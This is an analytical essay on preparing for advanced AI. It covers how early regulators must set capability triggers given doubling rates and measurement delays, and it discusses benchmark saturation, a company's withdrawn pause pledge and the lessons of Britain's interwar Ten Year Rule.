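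The company tests its models for dangerous abilities and sets thresholds at which misuse could occur. It then prepares safety measures according to forecasts of when a model will reach each threshold. An error in these forecasts does less harm under this approach because the measures take less time to put in place.

Shah and colleagues leave out foundational research that might take many years, though they say it could make AI safer than the quicker measures can. That is reasonable for one paper about one company's preparations. But if every developer and funder made the same choice, the world would have only quick measures in 2035. Toby Ord worries about this neglect of slow projects.

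The approach also depends on some warning. Shah and colleagues assume that AI's abilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually, so developers can find flaws in their measures as they go. They don't assume any limit on how fast those abilities grow in calendar time, because AI may speed up its own development. A company could see every warning sign in the right order and still have only weeks between them.

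### Plans that say when they will stop working

Quick measures can also provide temporary protection while slower ones are under way. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who work on water management in the Netherlands, published Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a method for planning such sequences. Planners identify the conditions under which each action would stop being good enough and the actions that could then replace it. They then choose a first action that leaves good options open.

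Suppose a dyke protects a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. That might happen in 2050 if the sea rises quickly, or in 2080 if it rises slowly. The town's engineers can agree to build the dyke, keep land free for a larger one and measure the sea level, without agreeing on when the sea will reach that height. Both scenarios then lead to the same sequence of actions on different dates.

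The electricity regulator could do the same with attacks on control-room software, where the relevant condition is how long attackers need to exploit a newly discovered flaw.

| Action | Good enough while attackers need more than | Time needed to prepare the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Operators install security fixes within 60 days | 60 days | 12 months |
| Operators install security fixes within 2 days | 2 days | 6 months |
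| Operators disconnect control rooms from outside networks and run more of the grid by hand | No minimum, but this is slow and expensive | None |

The regulator can't wait until attackers need exactly 60 days before moving on from the 60-day rule, because the next action takes a year to prepare. It has to start preparing earlier, when it sees a *trigger*, an observation it has named in advance.

### How early the trigger has to be

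Suppose a measure of AI's ability doubles every *d* months, and the response takes *R* months, including the time to decide on it. During the response, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(*R*/*d*). To finish in time, the institution must therefore start at

*trigger level* = *feared level* / 2^(*R*/*d*).

If the response takes 12 months and the measure doubles every four months, the measure will double three times before the response is complete, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the feared level. METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 is a doubling every 89 days. At that rate, the measure would double 4.1 times in 12 months, and the trigger would have to be set at about one seventeenth of the feared level.

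This assumes that someone notices as soon as AI reaches the trigger. In the worst case, AI reaches it the day after a measurement, and nobody finds out until the next one. The interval between measurements therefore has to be added to *R*.

| How often someone measures | Trigger if the measure doubles every four months | Trigger if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | 1/8 of the feared level | 1/17 |
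| Every three months | 1/13 | 1/35 |
| Once a year | 1/64 | 1/295 |

Sarma and colleagues say annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, and prefer something closer to the constant monitoring of financial markets. The table supports their view. An agency that measured AI once a year and feared systems able to complete 1,000-hour tasks would have to start responding when AI could complete tasks of about 16 hours, or about three and a half hours at the faster rate. With continuous measurement, it could wait until AI could complete tasks of 125 hours, or 58 hours at the faster rate.

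Late reports lower the trigger, just as infrequent measurement does. If the agency measured every three months but companies told it about new models 83 days late, the same delay as in OpenAI's report of the Medicare incident, the trigger would fall from one thirteenth to about one twenty-second at the four-month rate. Accelerating growth would lower the trigger too. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, AI's measured ability would grow between ten- and elevenfold in a year instead of eightfold.

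Preparation raises the trigger. If licensing takes 24 months from start to finish, its trigger is one sixty-fourth of the feared level, so early that hardly anyone would support acting on it. Once the agency has done the 18 months of preparation, only six months of work remain, so the agency can wait until AI reaches about a third of the feared level, when the evidence will be much better.

The regulator's measure falls instead of rising, so the regulator multiplies its limit to find when to start preparing. If the time attackers need halves every four months, the regulator should start preparing two-day fixes when attackers still need 480 days, eight times its limit of 60. If attackers now need only about ten hours, as the Australian minister claimed, the regulator's first two actions are already inadequate, and it should be preparing operators to disconnect.

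The formula works only for measures that grow by doubling. One of the RAND review's example triggers is that AI systems have substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. A share can't double once it passes half, and it may stay low for years and then rise quickly. The agency would therefore have to estimate directly how long the rise would take.

### When a measure stops working

The agency would probably use METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. But METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it had already estimated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. An agency that feared 1,000-hour tasks could not reliably observe a trigger at 125 hours or at 58, and AI has already passed the triggers low enough for METR to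 measure. METR also could not reliably measure another of the RAND review's examples, AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own.

If the agency can't observe its trigger, it should choose another measure or start the response now. If it waits for a better test, AI might reach 125 hours before that test is ready.

Other tests have failed by becoming too easy. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which human experts score about 90%. One of the best models scored about 43% in 2020, and another scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. A government that had set a trigger at 90% might have seen scores barely change for years while AI improved greatly in other ways.

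The RAND review's indicators also became outdated quickly. It puts AI well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning problems, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But an earlier chapter gives a score of roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Sarma and colleagues recommend following several imperfect signals together, which would at least leave others to rely on if one test failed.

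### When nobody acts on the signal

Sarma and colleagues also doubt that "trip wires", thresholds that automatically trigger a response, would work. AI has already passed professional examinations, mastered tests that researchers expected to last for years, and gained users extremely fast, all without dramatic changes in policy. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

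This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because governments had not promised to do anything when AI passed a law exam. Their inaction shows only that impressive results don't produce policy by themselves. A better test would be a case where someone had made such a promise.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But anyone whose plan relied on the pledge can no longer count on a pause.

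The pledge was vulnerable because the company it burdened could also rewrite it. Laws are harder to change, though European lawmakers postponed duties in their own AI law by a year or more. The agency should test whether its plan works without such promises, as it did for voluntary access.

### Should a trigger start an action or a review?

A review lets people consider what those who set the threshold could not foresee. The test may have been faulty, or a company may have trained its model to do well on it. The model may also have the ability in question but be too expensive for attackers to use. Sarma and colleagues favour triggers that lead to a review. They want governments to name observations that would make them reconsider their assumptions, without committing to a particular response.

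An automatic action saves the time a review would take. If deciding takes up three of the 12 months in the agency's response, automatic action cuts the response to nine months and raises the trigger from one eighth of the feared level to about one fifth. The agency can then wait until AI completes tasks of about 210 hours instead of 125, which lowers the risk of acting on a false alarm. Opponents also lose the chance to argue for delay at a review meeting.

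Whether an action starts automatically or needs a review first can depend on how easily the agency could undo it. The agency could automatically start cheap, reversible actions, such as measuring AI monthly instead of quarterly or adding people to the incident rota. Licensing deserves a review, because a mistake could damage an industry for years. To prevent long delays, the agency could set a 30-day deadline for the review, after which the prepared action goes ahead unless the director records a reason for stopping it.

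### Britain's Ten Year Rule

Without a default of that kind, a review can leave a bad assumption in place for years. In August 1919 the British government told its armed forces to budget on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* quotes Prime Minister David Lloyd George telling parliament that month that the state had to pay its debts and pensions and could make considerable savings only in armaments.

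The Cabinet's *The Basis of Navy Estimates* records that in 1928 Winston Churchill, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, asked for a review of the assumptions behind military spending. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised ministers on military planning, recommended that July that the forces should assume "at any given date" that no major war would come for ten years. Churchill got the Cabinet to apply the rule until someone formally cancelled it.

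The rule did have safeguards. According to the Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates*, the committee proposed to review the assumption every year before the forces drew up their budgets, and its secretary had to remind the prime minister. Any department that thought circumstances had changed had a duty to ask for an earlier review.

Britain went to war in September 1939, so the assumption that no major war would come for ten years was correct until September 1929. The problem was that the assumption renewed automatically. If ministers had kept the date they implied in July 1928, the forces would have had about six years left to prepare by 1932. Under the self-renewing rule they still had ten, and always would. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, had objected that a country should never be "nine and a half years away from preparedness".

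The reviews were slow to correct this. In April 1931 the head of the navy warned that the fleet could no longer protect British trade in a war. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald wanted to drop the rule that year, but the foreign secretary blocked him. Japan invaded Manchuria in September, and after further protests from the military chiefs, the Cabinet cancelled the rule on 23 March 1932. By then the rule had been wrong for two and a half years, because war was only seven and a half years away.

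Cancelling the rule did not produce any weapons. The Cabinet added that its decision must not justify higher spending without regard to the country's very serious financial position. In 1933 a government speaker explained, according to the parliamentary record Hansard, that a rise in the army's budget merely reversed the previous year's cuts. Ministers had made those cuts because they considered national bankruptcy a greater danger than inefficient armed forces. The contents of Gibbs's official history, *Grand Strategy*, date the first report on what the forces lacked to between November 1933 and February 1934. They date the Cabinet's consideration of it to May to July 1934, more than two years after the signal.

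Historians disagree about how much harm the rule itself did. Many long regarded it as the basis of the Treasury's control over the armed forces from 1919 to 1932. Silverman's *The Ten Year Rule* (1971) describes Churchill enforcing it in the early 1920s. Ferris's *Treasury Control, the Ten Year Rule and British Service Policies, 1919-1924* (1987) argues instead that the rule had little effect on the forces' policies before 1924. Bell's *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule* (2010) argues that its effect was modest even in the later 1920s, and that Churchill neither started it nor bears responsibility for its effects after he left office in 1929.

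The spending figures support the revisionists for the early years. Annual defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £189 million in 1921–22 and £102 million in 1932. About 87% of that fall came in the first two years, when Britain was demobilising after the First World War. Money also explains much of the delay after 1932, when the rule no longer existed. Even in 1936 the government postponed an air force programme by six months to avoid disrupting industry. But the rule probably mattered between 1925 and 1932, because the Treasury could cite it whenever the forces asked for more money.

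Britain's defence spending rose from 2.2% to 6.9% of national income between 1933 and 1938, according to the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank. Britain could find the money once ministers decided they had to. The electricity regulator would face the same delay if its trigger merely changed the date in its plan, because operators would still have to find the money for faster security fixes. The regulator should get that spending approved in advance, so that the signal releases the money.
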